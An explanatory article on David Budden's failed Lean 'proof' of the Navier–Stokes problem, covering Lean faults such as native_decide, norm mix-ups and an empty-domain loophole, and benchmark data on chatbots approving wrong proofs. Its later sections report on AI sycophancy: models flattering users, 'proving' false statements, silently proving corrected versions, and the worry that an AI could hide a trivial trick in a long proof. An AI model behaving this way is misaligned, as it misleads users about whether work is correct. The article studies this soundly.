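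An axiom doesn't always disqualify a proof. Rute wrote his post about standards on 28 December, after what he called a recent situation on X, almost certainly this one. He accepted that an author might use an axiom for an important earlier result that is too hard to verify in Lean. But he also estimated that every axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust, so ten axioms would make it about a thousand times harder. No one on the forum listed Budden's axioms, so it is unclear how many were established results rather than wishful thinking.

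A commenter under *Outcome of David Budden's Navier-Stokes Lean proof claim* noticed a different fault in ns-lite.lean. The file defined NSSolution, apparently to describe a solution of the equations. According to the commenter, the physical quantities in it were functions from ℝ to ℝ, which take one real number and return one real number. A velocity field takes four numbers, three for position and one for time, and returns three, one for each direction. Some quantities depend on a single number, such as total kinetic energy over time, but a solution must include a velocity and a pressure that vary over space.

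A proof about functions of a single number would not have addressed the prize problem. If that number was a position, incompressibility would force the fluid to have the same velocity everywhere, since otherwise it would pile up somewhere. A velocity that is the same everywhere and fades at large distances must be zero. If the number was a time, the file had no space for a fluid to move in.

Only one file compiled, after Glazer's coaching, and Rute called it "quite incomplete." He also thought Budden had mistakenly used the sup norm instead of the L2 norm. A norm is a measure of size. For a velocity of (3, 4, 0), the L2 norm is the ordinary length, √(3² + 4² + 0²) = 5, and the sup norm is the largest component, 4. The mistake is easy to make in Mathlib because a plain list of three real numbers comes with the sup norm. To get the ordinary length, the author has to use a separate type, EuclideanSpace.

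The mix-up is harmless for some purposes, such as checking that a velocity stays finite, because a velocity's ordinary length (its L2 norm) is always between 1 and √3 times its sup norm. But it makes exact calculations wrong. Kinetic energy depends on the square of the ordinary length, which is 25 here, while the sup norm would give 16. The sup norm also depends on the choice of axes. If one axis points along the motion, the same velocity becomes (5, 0, 0) and its sup norm rises from 4 to 5, although the flow hasn't changed. The law that limits a flow's total energy therefore doesn't hold with the sup norm as the measure of speed.

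Mathematicians also use both names for a whole flow. Its sup norm is then the highest speed anywhere, and its L2 norm is the square root of the squared speed added up over all of space. Rute's remark was too brief to show which meaning he intended, though the earlier one fits Mathlib's defaults better. Confusing the two norms of a whole flow would be a much worse mistake, because the energy law limits only the L2 norm, and a similar limit on the highest speed would rule out breakdown.

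### The proof that e⁻² is less than 0.14

On Freeman's thread, Olšák quoted a line that Budden's first file allegedly contained:

```lean
have h_exp : Real.exp (-2) < 0.14 := by native_decide
```

The word "have" introduces an intermediate fact for use later in a proof, in this case that e⁻² is less than 0.14. That is true, since e⁻² is about 0.1353, but the method used to prove it is faulty. The last word, native_decide, is a tactic, which is a command that tries to construct a proof automatically.

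The native_decide tactic is for yes-or-no questions that a program can answer. Suppose an author needs to prove that 1,000,003 is prime. Mathlib has a program that tests whether a number is prime, and a proof that the program is correct. With the ordinary tactic "decide", Lean's kernel works through the program step by step, which is safe but can be very slow. With native_decide, Lean compiles the program to machine code and runs it, which is faster. According to Lean's documentation, if the answer is yes, the tactic adds an axiom asserting that result.

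The axiom is necessary because the kernel receives only the answer to the calculation. Anyone who accepts the theorem must therefore also trust Lean's compiler, which is much larger than the kernel, and any faster substitute that a programmer has attached to a function. If a function's official definition gives "no" and its substitute gives "yes", native_decide can prove something false. People have deliberately proved false statements this way, and Mathlib bans the tactic. When Budden posted his files, the axiom was a general one named Lean.ofReduceBool. Breitner (2026), in *Heads up*, announced a change that gives each calculation its own named axiom, so that readers can see which results they are taking on trust.

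None of this would have helped with e⁻², because native_decide had no program to run. Mathlib defines a real number through infinite sequences of fractions that get closer and closer to its value. For e⁻², the fractions might be 0.1, 0.13, 0.135 and so on. A program can read only finitely many of them, so if two numbers are equal, it may never be able to rule out a tiny difference between them. No program can therefore settle every comparison between real numbers, and Mathlib doesn't supply one for native_decide to use. An add-on package lets the tactic settle many such comparisons, but nobody reported that Budden's file used it.

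Snir Broshi, another forum member, posted a valid proof of the inequality with only three lines of tactics. The first line rewrites e⁻² as the square of e⁻¹. The second uses a theorem already in Mathlib, that e⁻¹ is less than 0.3678794412, and the third does the arithmetic:

e⁻² = (e⁻¹)² < 0.3678794412² < 0.1354 < 0.14

Even the rough bound e⁻¹ < 0.37 would have been enough, since 0.37² is 0.1369. So the mistake was easy to repair, and it doesn't mean the surrounding argument was wrong.

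Rute and Glazer disagreed about how much the use of native_decide mattered. Rute thought that someone on X who was very worried about it was overreacting. He granted that the tactic is inconsistent in theory but said that it has practical uses and can serve as a first step. He saw more basic problems with Budden's code, since it didn't compile at that point. Before Budden's claim, in a May 2025 discussion titled *Trusting native_decide* (Voss, 2025), Rute had already suggested using the tactic for a first approximation and replacing it later with something more trustworthy.

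Glazer called the tactic "a yellow flag rather than a red flag", but he thought the criticism was fair because anyone who claims to have proved a very famous conjecture in Lean has a duty to meet the highest standards. This is compatible with the view of Rute, who was judging how dangerous the tactic is in general. It is reasonable to use native_decide in a draft, but readers of a finished proof of a prize problem shouldn't have to trust the compiler when three lines would avoid it.

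Using the tactic is also weak evidence of bad faith. GasStationManager, a pseudonymous forum member, noted in *Automated verification of native_decide* (2025) that several AI systems produce proofs with it and that most of these uses are harmless. Boris Alexeev, who works on formal proofs of Erdős problems, wrote that he had unknowingly posted such proofs. Olšák objected that the author expected the tactic to do something it can't do, not that it appeared in the file.

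### Why a compiled file might still have proved nothing

Even if Budden had fixed every error and removed every extra axiom, examiners would still have had to check the statement of his theorem. He reportedly planned to use the one in LeanMillenniumPrizeProblems, a collection published by the group LeanDojo. No forum member said it was in any of the files he released, and ns-lite.lean evidently had its own definition of a solution. The faults in LeanDojo's statement therefore affect the proof he promised more than the code he posted.

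The statement had a smoothness half and a breakdown half, joined by "or". The smoothness half required that, for every permitted problem, there is a solution whose finishing time T equals infinity. On the evening of 2 January, Skrivan was reading the file on his phone and noticed that T was a real number. Infinity is not a real number, so Lean compares the two in a larger system called WithTop ℝ, which consists of all the real numbers and one extra element, ⊤, for infinity. An ordinary number is still ordinary after Lean places it in the larger system, so it can never equal ⊤. Stripped of everything to do with fluids, the fault is this:

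```lean
example (T : ℝ) : (T : WithTop ℝ) ≠ ⊤ := by
  simp
```

The tactic "simp" simplifies a statement using known facts, and here it finishes the proof immediately. Olšák used it in the same way to prove that no problem in LeanDojo's file has a smooth solution for all time. His proof was a few lines long, contained no fluid dynamics, and would also have worked for a fluid at rest, which stays smooth forever.

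The breakdown half said, in effect, that some solution lasts for a finite time and no other solution lasts longer. Skrivan saw that this half was also easy to refute because of the way the file described the region of space and time where the equations must hold. The author had given this region, called "domain", a default value that covered all times from 0 to T. He apparently thought that this fixed the region. But in Lean a default only applies if nobody supplies another value. This toy version has the same fault, with time in whole seconds:

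```lean
structure StillWater where
  T : ℕ
  domain : Set ℕ := {t | t < T}
  speed : ℕ → ℕ
  still : ∀ t ∈ domain, speed t = 0

example : StillWater :=
  { T := 5
    domain := ∅
    speed := fun _ => 7
    still := by simp }
```

The definition is supposed to describe water that doesn't move before time T. The example describes water moving at speed 7 at all times, but Lean should accept it because the condition only requires the speed to be zero at every time in the domain, and the domain is the empty set, ∅. A condition on every member of an empty set is always true because the set has no members to violate it.

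Olšák applied this to the real file. He took any supposedly longest-lasting solution, replaced its domain with the empty set, and added 1 to its finishing time. The new object counted as a solution because the equations no longer had to hold anywhere, and it lasted longer than the original. No solution could therefore be the longest-lasting, so the breakdown half was false for every problem. Olšák posted this proof less than three hours after Skrivan first described the finishing-time fault on the forum.

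Both halves were false, so the combined statement was false too. Budden couldn't have proved it as it stood unless he used an axiom that contradicted the rest of Lean. But he could have proved something that sounded just as impressive. For example, he could have posted thousands of lines about vortices that ended in the theorem that no smooth solution lasts for all time. The theorem could have compiled with only the standard axioms, and a casual reader would have taken it for a proof of breakdown. Yet the proof could have depended on a single use of the finishing-time fault, with all the lines about vortices irrelevant.

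Repairing only the finishing time would have made matters worse. If the finishing time T could be infinite, anyone could have "proved" smoothness by making it infinite and choosing an empty domain. With both faults repaired, LeanDojo's statement would still have required only a proof that Fefferman's alternative A or alternative C is true. At least one of them must be, and proving that takes no knowledge of fluids. To win the prize, someone has to prove a particular one. Johan Commelin, a Lean expert, had pointed out in March 2025 that a proof of the statement would count only if it began by choosing which alternative to prove.

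Other experts had given similar warnings that month, when the collection's author announced it on the forum. Joseph (2025), in *Formalization of the Millennium Prize Problems*, said he was not a mathematician and asked for corrections, though he listed the Navier–Stokes problem on all of space as fully formalised. Kim Morrison explained to him that a default value lets someone "override it with anything they want". Skrivan described the empty-domain trick and joked that it could earn $1 million. The trick still worked more than nine months later. Glazer, who had been encouraging people to use the collection, called it "quite irresponsible" that LeanDojo had rated one of its Navier–Stokes statements 5 out of 5 for completeness.

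Skrivan worried that if an AI hid such a trick in a long proof for Budden, Lean's reputation would suffer. Rute replied that Lean users would quickly scrutinise any claimed proof of a prize problem and work out whether it was real mathematics or "trivial broken Lean". He also expected journals and prize committees to wait for that scrutiny. He was more worried about minor theorems, which don't attract the same attention. Buzzard wasn't concerned about Lean's reputation either, since plenty of public Lean projects already contained nonsense and the community had never endorsed LeanDojo's collection.

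The events of that evening mostly support Rute. People needed only hours to refute the statement once a famous claim led them to read it closely. But it had stood for months after experts publicly explained one of its main faults, which supports his worry about results that nobody is watching.

### The corrected statement

Forum members reported the faults to LeanDojo on 3 January. Rute also wanted a correct statement somewhere more official, so Skrivan drafted one for Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's public collection of open problems written in Lean. His first draft had one theorem for smoothness without a force and another for breakdown with a force allowed. While discussing it, he realised that both could be true, as alternatives A and C can. Wieser pointed out that the official description lists four alternatives, and Skrivan decided to write all four separately. The proof OpenAI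 published in September 2026 is of breakdown with a force.

The first draft also had a serious gap that nobody in the thread mentioned. It required the initial velocity to be smooth and to fade at large distances, but it didn't require the initial flow to be incompressible. This allowed a fluid to start by rushing outwards from a point in every direction, with velocity x·e^(−|x|²) at position x. That velocity is smooth and fades quickly, but no incompressible fluid can move like that, because nothing replaces the fluid that leaves the centre. No solution can start from it, so the draft's smoothness theorem was false and its breakdown theorem was easy to prove. Skrivan had just spent an evening finding similar errors in someone else's file, so the gap is good evidence that the problem is hard to state correctly.

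Skrivan submitted a version to the collection a little over an hour after posting the draft. Yaël Dillies, one of its reviewers, warned that checking it might take a while, and admitted to approving some wrong statements for other problems the week before. Wieser suggested adding known results about the equations, because an AI system would probably prove those long before the main problem and might expose mistakes in the definitions. Skrivan left that to others. He thought stating even the partial results would be much harder, and that one might require mathematics Mathlib didn't yet have.

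By May 2026 the collection had a file that follows Fefferman's four alternatives one by one. Its theorem names closely match those in Skrivan's draft, so it probably developed from his submission. It requires the initial velocity to be incompressible and measures energy with the L2 norm. It also settles Skrivan's question about the starting moment. Lean's ordinary derivative at time 0 depends on values just before time 0, which have no physical meaning here, and if the derivative doesn't exist, Lean sets it to zero. The newer file uses a one-sided derivative that depends only on times from 0 onwards.

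LeanDojo took longer. Its maintainers closed the empty-domain loophole in April 2026, according to *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*. They removed the "or" statement in June, restored it in July and removed it again in September. The repository now includes a complete Lean proof of the "or" statement to warn readers not to mistake it for the prize problem. Contributors who propose changing a statement are now also expected to supply a test showing that the new version isn't trivially true or false.

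## How much does a chatbot's approval say about a proof?

According to Jones, Budden asked a chatbot to check his mathematics in words that invited approval. No reply has come to light. If the chatbot approved, how much that should have raised his confidence depends on how often the model approves correct proofs and how often it approves incorrect ones. If a model approved every proof, its approval would be no evidence that a proof was correct, however good the model was at mathematics. Several research groups have measured both rates, including for the GPT-5.2 models that Budden probably used.

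### What ChatGPT 5.2 could do

There was some reason to trust ChatGPT with serious mathematics in December 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro, the version Jones seems to have named, solved 15 of the 48 problems (31%) in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems with definite answers. The previous record was 19%. OpenAI had access to 28 of the problems and their solutions, but Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved 5 of those 28 and 10 of the 20 that OpenAI hadn't seen, so memorised answers don't explain the score. Mathematicians who read the solutions mostly liked them, though some complained of imprecision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*.

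A study from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) is closer to Budden's situation. In *Early Evidence of Vibe-Proving with Consumer LLMs*, Verbeken, Vagenende and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT-5.2 (Thinking), which any subscriber could use, to prove a conjecture that Ran and Teng published in 2024. The conjecture is about a family of square tables of non-negative numbers in which every row adds up to 1. Each table has characteristic numbers called eigenvalues, and the conjecture describes exactly where the complex ones can lie.

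The proof took seven chat threads and four drafts, in a repeated cycle of generating, refereeing and repairing arguments. Verbeken and colleagues found the model most useful for finding a strategy, and human experts essential for making sure the final argument was correct. One of the researchers, Andres Algaba, told SciTechDaily that once a model can produce candidate proofs quickly, "the bottleneck then becomes human verification". The university's announcement has a bolder title, *ChatGPT can autonomously provide mathematical proofs*.

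Chatbots had other successes around that time. Late in 2025 Kevin Barreto, a mathematics undergraduate, and a collaborator named Price started a craze by giving a free version of ChatGPT open problems from a website devoted to the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. In physics, GPT-5.2 Pro found a pattern in a series of worked cases and proposed a general formula. A version of GPT-5.2 with extra software around it then proved the formula in about 12 hours, according to Anthropic's *Roundup Feb 2026* (2026).

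*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, posed ten questions that had come up in its authors' own research. According to The Sociable, AI systems including GPT-5.2 Pro (GPT-5.1 Pro in some reports) and Google's Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten, and two held up when experts read them. The models could evidently do some research mathematics, but a user with only their confidence to go on couldn't have told which two proofs were good.

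### Why a model approves a false proof

Training is part of the explanation. Developers ask people to compare pairs of replies, train a second model (a reward model) to predict which reply people will prefer, and then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score well with that model. Suppose a rater compares two reviews of a forty-page proof, one that praises it and suggests small improvements and another that objects that step 23 doesn't follow. A rater who can't tell whether step 23 is right may well prefer the friendly review, and the training then pushes the chatbot towards friendly reviews. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) cites earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who traced sycophancy to human feedback and reward models that favour persuasive but untruthful replies. There may also be a commercial motive. *A Journey into “AI Psychosis”*, from the McGill Office for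 Science and Society, argues that companies make chatbots agreeable to keep people using them, although it offers this as commentary, not measurement.

The wording of a request can also reveal the answer the user hopes for. Petrov and colleagues tested this with problems from mathematics competitions held in 2025. A language model altered each problem to make a plausible but false statement, and a former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad reviewed the results. One original problem was to find the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a certain hexagon. The altered version was to prove the false claim that the difference is 40. The final set had 504 such problems.

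GPT-5 produced a "proof" of the false statement 29% of the time, the lowest rate among ten models. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 37.5% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.1 70% of the time. The rates depended heavily on difficulty. On problems that required a full proof, GPT-5 accepted the false version in 21.5% of cases where it could solve the original and 47.7% where it couldn't. The risk is therefore greater for anyone working on a famous open problem, which nobody has solved.

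Earlier turns in a conversation can make false proofs more likely. In another experiment, Petrov and colleagues asked a model to propose a theorem, secretly replaced its reply with one of their false statements, and then asked it to prove "its own" theorem. The rate of false proofs rose by up to 15.6 percentage points. That conversation had only three turns, whereas someone who develops a proof with a chatbot for days may repeat the same premise in hundreds of messages, and the model's earlier agreement becomes part of the text it continues. *AI Craziness Notes*, by the blogger thezvi, observes that the worst cases of chatbots reinforcing delusions consistently seem to come in chats with many turns. That observation is about delusions in general, and long technical conversations may be different.

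Sycophancy can't be the whole explanation, because models also approve wrong proofs when no user has a stake in the answer. Finding one wrong step in a long, fluent argument is hard. A typical error in analysis, the branch of mathematics that includes the Navier–Stokes problem, is to confuse convergence at each point with convergence everywhere at once. For example, at any fixed x strictly between 0 and 1, the values of the functions x, x², x³ and so on shrink towards zero. Yet every one of these functions exceeds 0.99 somewhere close to 1, so they never become small everywhere at once. A proof can establish the first kind of convergence on page 3, use the second on page 20, and still read well. A similar error about a fluid would be to treat "the speed is finite at every point" as "the speed stays below one fixed limit everywhere", which is a much stronger claim.

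To catch the slip, a reader has to remember on page 20 exactly what page 3 established. Language models tend to get worse at a task as their input gets longer, and *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason why checking a whole proof at once works badly. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes another failure, in which a grader based on OpenAI's o3 model sometimes noticed that a proof depended on a false claim but treated it as a missing justification and gave the failed proof partial credit.

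### How often models approve wrong proofs

Budden reportedly asked chatbots to check a proof he supplied, which is a different task from asking them to prove a false statement. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models check university-level proofs. Five models wrote proofs for 272 problems, 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours marking them, and seven models then graded the same proofs using marking schemes the experts had refined. GPT-5.2 Pro agreed with the experts across the widest range of subjects, but it still passed 38% of the proofs they had failed. The most lenient grader, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, passed 75% of them.

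*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test in July 2026 with newer models and 888 expert-graded proofs. The table shows the results for several models. Its last column divides the approval rate for correct proofs by the approval rate for incorrect ones. A ratio of 1 would mean that a model's approval is no evidence that a proof is correct.

| Model | Test | Approves right proofs | Approves wrong proofs | Ratio |
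|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Gonzalez and colleagues | about 91% | 38% | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | Kong and colleagues | 67% | 35% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | Kong and colleagues | 79% | 27% | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kong and colleagues | 78% | 29% | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kong and colleagues | 94% | 51% | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Kong and colleagues | 96% | 62% | 1.6 |

The 91% for GPT-5.2 Pro is calculated from its overall pass rate and the experts' pass rate. The two tests aren't directly comparable, and neither measures the rate for a typical proof. Kong and colleagues selected plausible proofs on which another model had given conflicting verdicts when asked repeatedly, so their set is harder than average. A supposed solution to a prize problem may be even harder to check.

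A chatbot can also reject a wrong proof for the wrong reasons. GPT-5.2 rejected 65% of the wrong proofs in the July test, but the figure fell to 51% when Kong and colleagues counted only rejections whose reasons matched the experts'. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 correct proofs, almost all because it was too strict, for instance about harmless notation. Most of the wrong proofs it accepted contained faulty reasoning, and others had structural faults such as an incomplete argument. GPT-5.5 seldom made structural errors in its own proofs, so a model can avoid a kind of mistake in its own work and still miss it when checking a proof.

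Models have improved since Budden made his claim, though unevenly. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which reports on the mathematics testing platform MathArena, describes a research-level test similar to BrokenMath. The test's 87 false statements come from altered abstracts of papers posted between February and April 2026. GPT-5.5 claimed to prove 28% of them, less than half the 62% for its predecessor, GPT-5.4. Other leading models that spring had higher rates, with 84% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and over 95% for Claude Opus 4.6.

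AI systems have also quickly become better at writing correct proofs. Later in 2026, First Proof's organisers tested four systems on a second batch of ten research problems, with a 24-hour limit and no human help after the start, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). An agent called ProofCouncil solved six of the ten with proofs that needed at most minor revisions, as *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports, while a single request to GPT-5.5 Pro solved four of the nine problems in the comparison. For the third batch, released in October 2026, the organisers changed the rules so that a wrong proof could score below zero, while a blank answer scored zero, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026). This rewards a system for recognising when it has failed, which matters a great deal to a user who can't judge the proof. The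 two grading tests in the table date from February and July 2026, so newer models may well be better at checking proofs than the table suggests.

### What one approval is worth, and what ten are worth

Suppose one in every 1,000 claimed proofs of a famous conjecture is right, and a model approves 95% of right proofs and 30% of wrong ones. The model is then about 3.2 times (95 ÷ 30) as likely to approve a right proof as a wrong one, which is a slightly better ratio than that of either GPT-5.2 model in the table.

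Out of 100,000 claimed proofs, 100 are right and 99,900 are wrong. The model approves 95 of the right ones and 29,970 of the wrong ones. An approved proof is therefore right with probability 95 ÷ 30,065, or about 0.3%. The approval has tripled the chance, but from a very low starting point. The general rule is:

odds after approval = odds before × (approval rate for right proofs ÷ approval rate for wrong proofs)

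Suppose the author asks ten times and gets ten approvals. If the answers were independent of each other, the author could multiply the odds by 3.17 ten times, a factor of about 100,000, and the chance that the proof is right would rise to 99%. An author can therefore become almost certain just by mistakenly treating ten answers from one model as ten separate pieces of evidence.

Repeated approvals aren't separate if the same feature of the proof misleads the model each time. In the extreme case, the model gives the same verdict however often the author asks, and ten approvals leave the chance that the proof is right at 0.3%. In a less extreme case, suppose 5% of wrong proofs contain a flaw that the model never detects, and its verdicts on the rest vary at random, with the overall approval rate for wrong proofs still at 30%. Ten approvals then rule out nearly all the other wrong proofs but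 none of that 5%. The chance that the proof is right reaches only 1.2%, and a hundred more approvals can't improve it.

This effect was strong in a test by Kong and colleagues, who trained a model to check proofs and ran it on 94 proofs it hadn't seen in training. In a single pass, it approved 23% of the wrong proofs. When they accepted a proof only if eight separate passes all approved it, 15% of the wrong proofs and 79% of the right ones got through. If the verdicts had been independent, fewer than one in 100,000 wrong proofs and only 19% of the right ones would have. In the one-in-1,000 example, these results would put the chance that the proof is right at 0.35% after one approval and 0.53% after eight, so the extra passes help far less than independent checks would.

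Other attempts to make a chatbot's judgments more reliable by repeating them have had mixed results. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-5 judged 48 wrong proofs of two hard olympiad problems and approved seven. Neither taking a majority vote over five judgments nor supplying a correct solution for comparison fixed this.

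### Which second checks help

Suppose, again as an illustration, that the model has approved a proof once, so the proof has a 0.32% chance of being right. The value of a second check depends on how many of the wrong proofs that passed the first also pass the second. All the rates in this table are invented, to show how much the choice of check could matter.

| Second check | Approves right proofs | Approves wrong proofs | Chance the proof is right |
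|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, same conversation | 99% | 95% | 0.33% |
| Adversarial prompt, same conversation | 85% | 60% | 0.45% |
| Adversarial prompt, fresh conversation | 85% | 45% | 0.60% |
| Adversarial prompt, different model | 85% | 30% | 0.89% |
| Careful human expert | 90% | 1% | 22% |
| Lean proof of the correct statement | 20% | almost none | nearly 100% |

Petrov and colleagues found that models produced fewer false proofs when told to check whether a statement was true before trying to prove it. DeepSeek-V3.1 improved most, by 34 percentage points. But much of the gain came from models that corrected the statement without saying so and proved the corrected version. An author who skimmed such a reply could easily take it for a proof of the original claim. Asking the model how sure it was helped little or not at all.

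Stricter instructions also made little difference to GPT-5.2 Pro in Gonzalez and colleagues' test. When they gave it a marking scheme that penalised the use of advanced theorems without derivation, the correlation between its scores and the experts' was 0.67, compared with 0.69 before. Using a stricter marking scheme isn't quite the same as asking the model to find an error, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from adversarial prompts. It does suggest that stricter instructions alone don't enable a model to detect flaws it would otherwise miss.

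**Fresh conversations.** The experiment with the planted theorem suggests that removing the conversation's history should help. thezvi passes on the advice to have another model criticise a supposed breakthrough without revealing whose idea it is, and warns that models often flatter even then. In a fresh conversation, the same model will still tend to miss the same kinds of error. Le Duc and Liberti (2025) reported one success in theorem proving with separate copies of GPT-5 working together as provers and verifiers, but that doesn't show how often such a verifier would accept a wrong proof.

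Fresh conversations are better used to check a proof in parts. Barkallah and colleagues had a model rewrite each proof as short modules, each with its own assumptions and conclusion, and then check every module separately. On olympiad problems, this found roughly 90% of the errors, about as many as checking the whole proof at once, with fewer false alarms. On 100 research papers whose authors had later admitted mistakes, it found considerably more of the errors than checking the whole proof did. The result on these long papers is more relevant to a prize-problem proof. However, a model may remove a gap in the argument while rewriting it, and the check would then miss that gap.

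Checking a proof with a second model helps if that model makes different mistakes, so the choice of model matters. When MathArena tested models on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, human graders gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 47% of the marks. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that Claude gave its own proofs 59%. GPT-5.4 matched the human score, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the proofs 66%, which was even higher than Claude's own grade.

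It is less clear whether models are more lenient towards their own proofs. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* reports that its o3-based grader made more errors on proofs by o3 than on those by other models. However, Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no favouritism between models of the same family after allowing for the quality of the proofs and the strictness of each judge. The main reason to check a proof with a different model is therefore that it may catch errors the first one misses, and possible favouritism is a weaker reason.

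Requiring several models to agree reduces false approvals. Grayzel (2026) tested this in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, using three inexpensive models on 1,000 olympiad solutions. When all three passed a solution, human graders agreed 85.5% of the time. That figure can't be applied to a prize problem, because the models had a correct proof and a marking scheme to work from, and a large share of the solutions were presumably right. If only one solution in 1,000 had been right, most of those that all three models passed would have been wrong.

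In the illustration, approval from an expert who approves only 1% of wrong proofs raises the chance that the proof is right to 22%, far more than any of the chatbot checks. The chance is still low because wrong proofs of famous conjectures vastly outnumber right ones. Approval from a second, equally careful expert who read the proof independently would raise it to 96%. First Proof's organisers used two or three referees for each submission in their second batch. Experts make mistakes, as Barkallah and colleagues' collection of flawed papers shows, but they also have quick tests for a hopeless approach, such as the one Tao's averaged equation provides.

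OpenAI also relied on experts for its own work. Its researchers entered an unreleased model in the first round of First Proof and had it exchange messages with ChatGPT to verify, format and polish the proofs. But according to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, they asked the model to expand some arguments after experts had commented, and the company acknowledged that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

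A strict Lean check of the correct statement will reject a wrong proof unless the checking software is faulty. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a benchmark of research problems, counts a problem as solved only if two separate checkers accept the Lean proof, and it uses no language model to decide. The formal statement still has to be right, which LeanDojo's version of the Navier–Stokes problem was not.

The invented 20% in the table reflects a drawback of this strictness, since many correct proofs are never put into Lean. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that in spring 2026 GPT-5.5 produced Lean proofs for only 17% of 41 results from recent research papers, even with tools for running Lean and searching its libraries. The lack of a finished Lean file is therefore only weak evidence against a proof. In the illustration, it lowers the chance that the proof is right from 0.32% to 0.25%.

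## Did chatbot agreement feed Budden's confidence?

A chatbot's approval says little about whether a proof is right, but it can still have a large effect on the person who asked for it. Jones explains Budden's claim in roughly this way. Spelled out, his explanation has four steps:

1. Budden relied on a chatbot for mathematics that he couldn't fully check himself.
2. The chatbot told him that the work was right, or nearly right.
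3. Its agreement made him surer than he would otherwise have been.
4. Because of that extra confidence, he announced a proof and bet on it before any expert had examined it.

There is some evidence that Budden used ChatGPT to produce mathematics he couldn't check. Jones attributes the equations to ChatGPT, Budden reportedly shared some of his prompts, and in January he mentioned language models while complaining about Lean. His inability to check the output is inferred from his publications, which are about machine learning. No chatbot reply has surfaced, so there is no direct evidence that a chatbot told him the proof was correct, but it is plausible. GPT-5.2 models approved more than a third of the wrong proofs in the grading tests, and an author who keeps patching a proof until the objections stop will usually get an approval.

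There is no evidence for the third step in Budden's own case, since nobody knows how sure he was before and after any particular conversation. The fourth step is partly supported. Budden seems to have announced his claimed proof before experts had looked at it, since his first file failed as soon as other people tried it and nobody has reported reviewing the mathematics beforehand. The reason that step gives for his doing so is an inference.

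An explanation can sound plausible at every step and still be more likely false than true. If each of the four steps had an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all four were true would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

The confirmatory prompts are the best evidence for Jones's explanation, but they also complicate it. People who ask a chatbot to confirm a finished proof are usually confident already. The replies may have sustained or increased Budden's confidence, but they can't have created the confidence he had when he wrote the prompts. That might have come from earlier conversations, or he might have started out confident.

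### Did the bet come before the chatbot work?

If Budden made his bet before he worked on the problem with a chatbot, the chatbot's agreement can't explain the bet. The date of the bet is uncertain, but the rules of *Outcome of David Budden's Navier-Stokes Lean proof claim* mention his wager with Hutter and King. That question was open by 21 December and the surviving copy is from 24 December, so he had bet by the 24th and probably by the 21st. In Learning Library's transcript, Jones mentions the bet first, then the equations and Lean file of the weekend of 20 December, then the promise of a full proof. If he was telling the story in order, the bet came before the release. But Budden could have been talking to ChatGPT for weeks before he released anything.

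OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. If Jones named the right model, the conversations behind the published equations took place in the nine or ten days before that weekend. GPT-5.2 could not have influenced a bet made in November, though an older model might have encouraged it. A bet made in mid-December could have followed days of approving replies.

If Budden made the bet first, he would also have had a reason to want approval. Someone with $10,000 at stake may word prompts more hopefully and read replies more generously than someone with nothing to lose. The bet would then help explain the prompts, which is the reverse of Jones's account.

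Any agreement Budden got from chatbots before 20 December can explain only his announcement. Kevin Buzzard recalled on the forum that the claim lost its credibility within hours, yet Budden was still working on it in January, after hearing from people who knew Lean far better than he did. A chatbot might have kept reassuring him, but he might have persisted for other reasons.

### Does agreement make people surer?

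Psychologists have tested the third step on other people. *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye, Globig and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 participants had short conversations with chatbots about political topics. Chatbots that validated participants' views made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged those views had the opposite effect. The validating chatbots also led people to rate their own intelligence and other good qualities more highly relative to the average person's.

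Participants regarded the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, so they had little reason to discount the agreement. The effect on certainty came mainly from a one-sided choice of facts, while validation mostly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. If the same is true when someone like Budden uses a chatbot to work on a proof, telling it to drop the compliments would do little good while its choice of facts remained one-sided.

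Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found a similar effect in quarrels between people. Their two experiments had 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who dealt with a sycophantic model became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more.

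A third study used a puzzle, which has a provable answer, unlike political opinions and quarrels. In the classic version, people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to discover the rule behind them. Someone might guess "numbers that go up by two". The example 8, 10, 12 fits that guess, but it also fits "even numbers" and "any rising numbers". A helper who keeps offering such examples makes the guess feel better supported without testing it.

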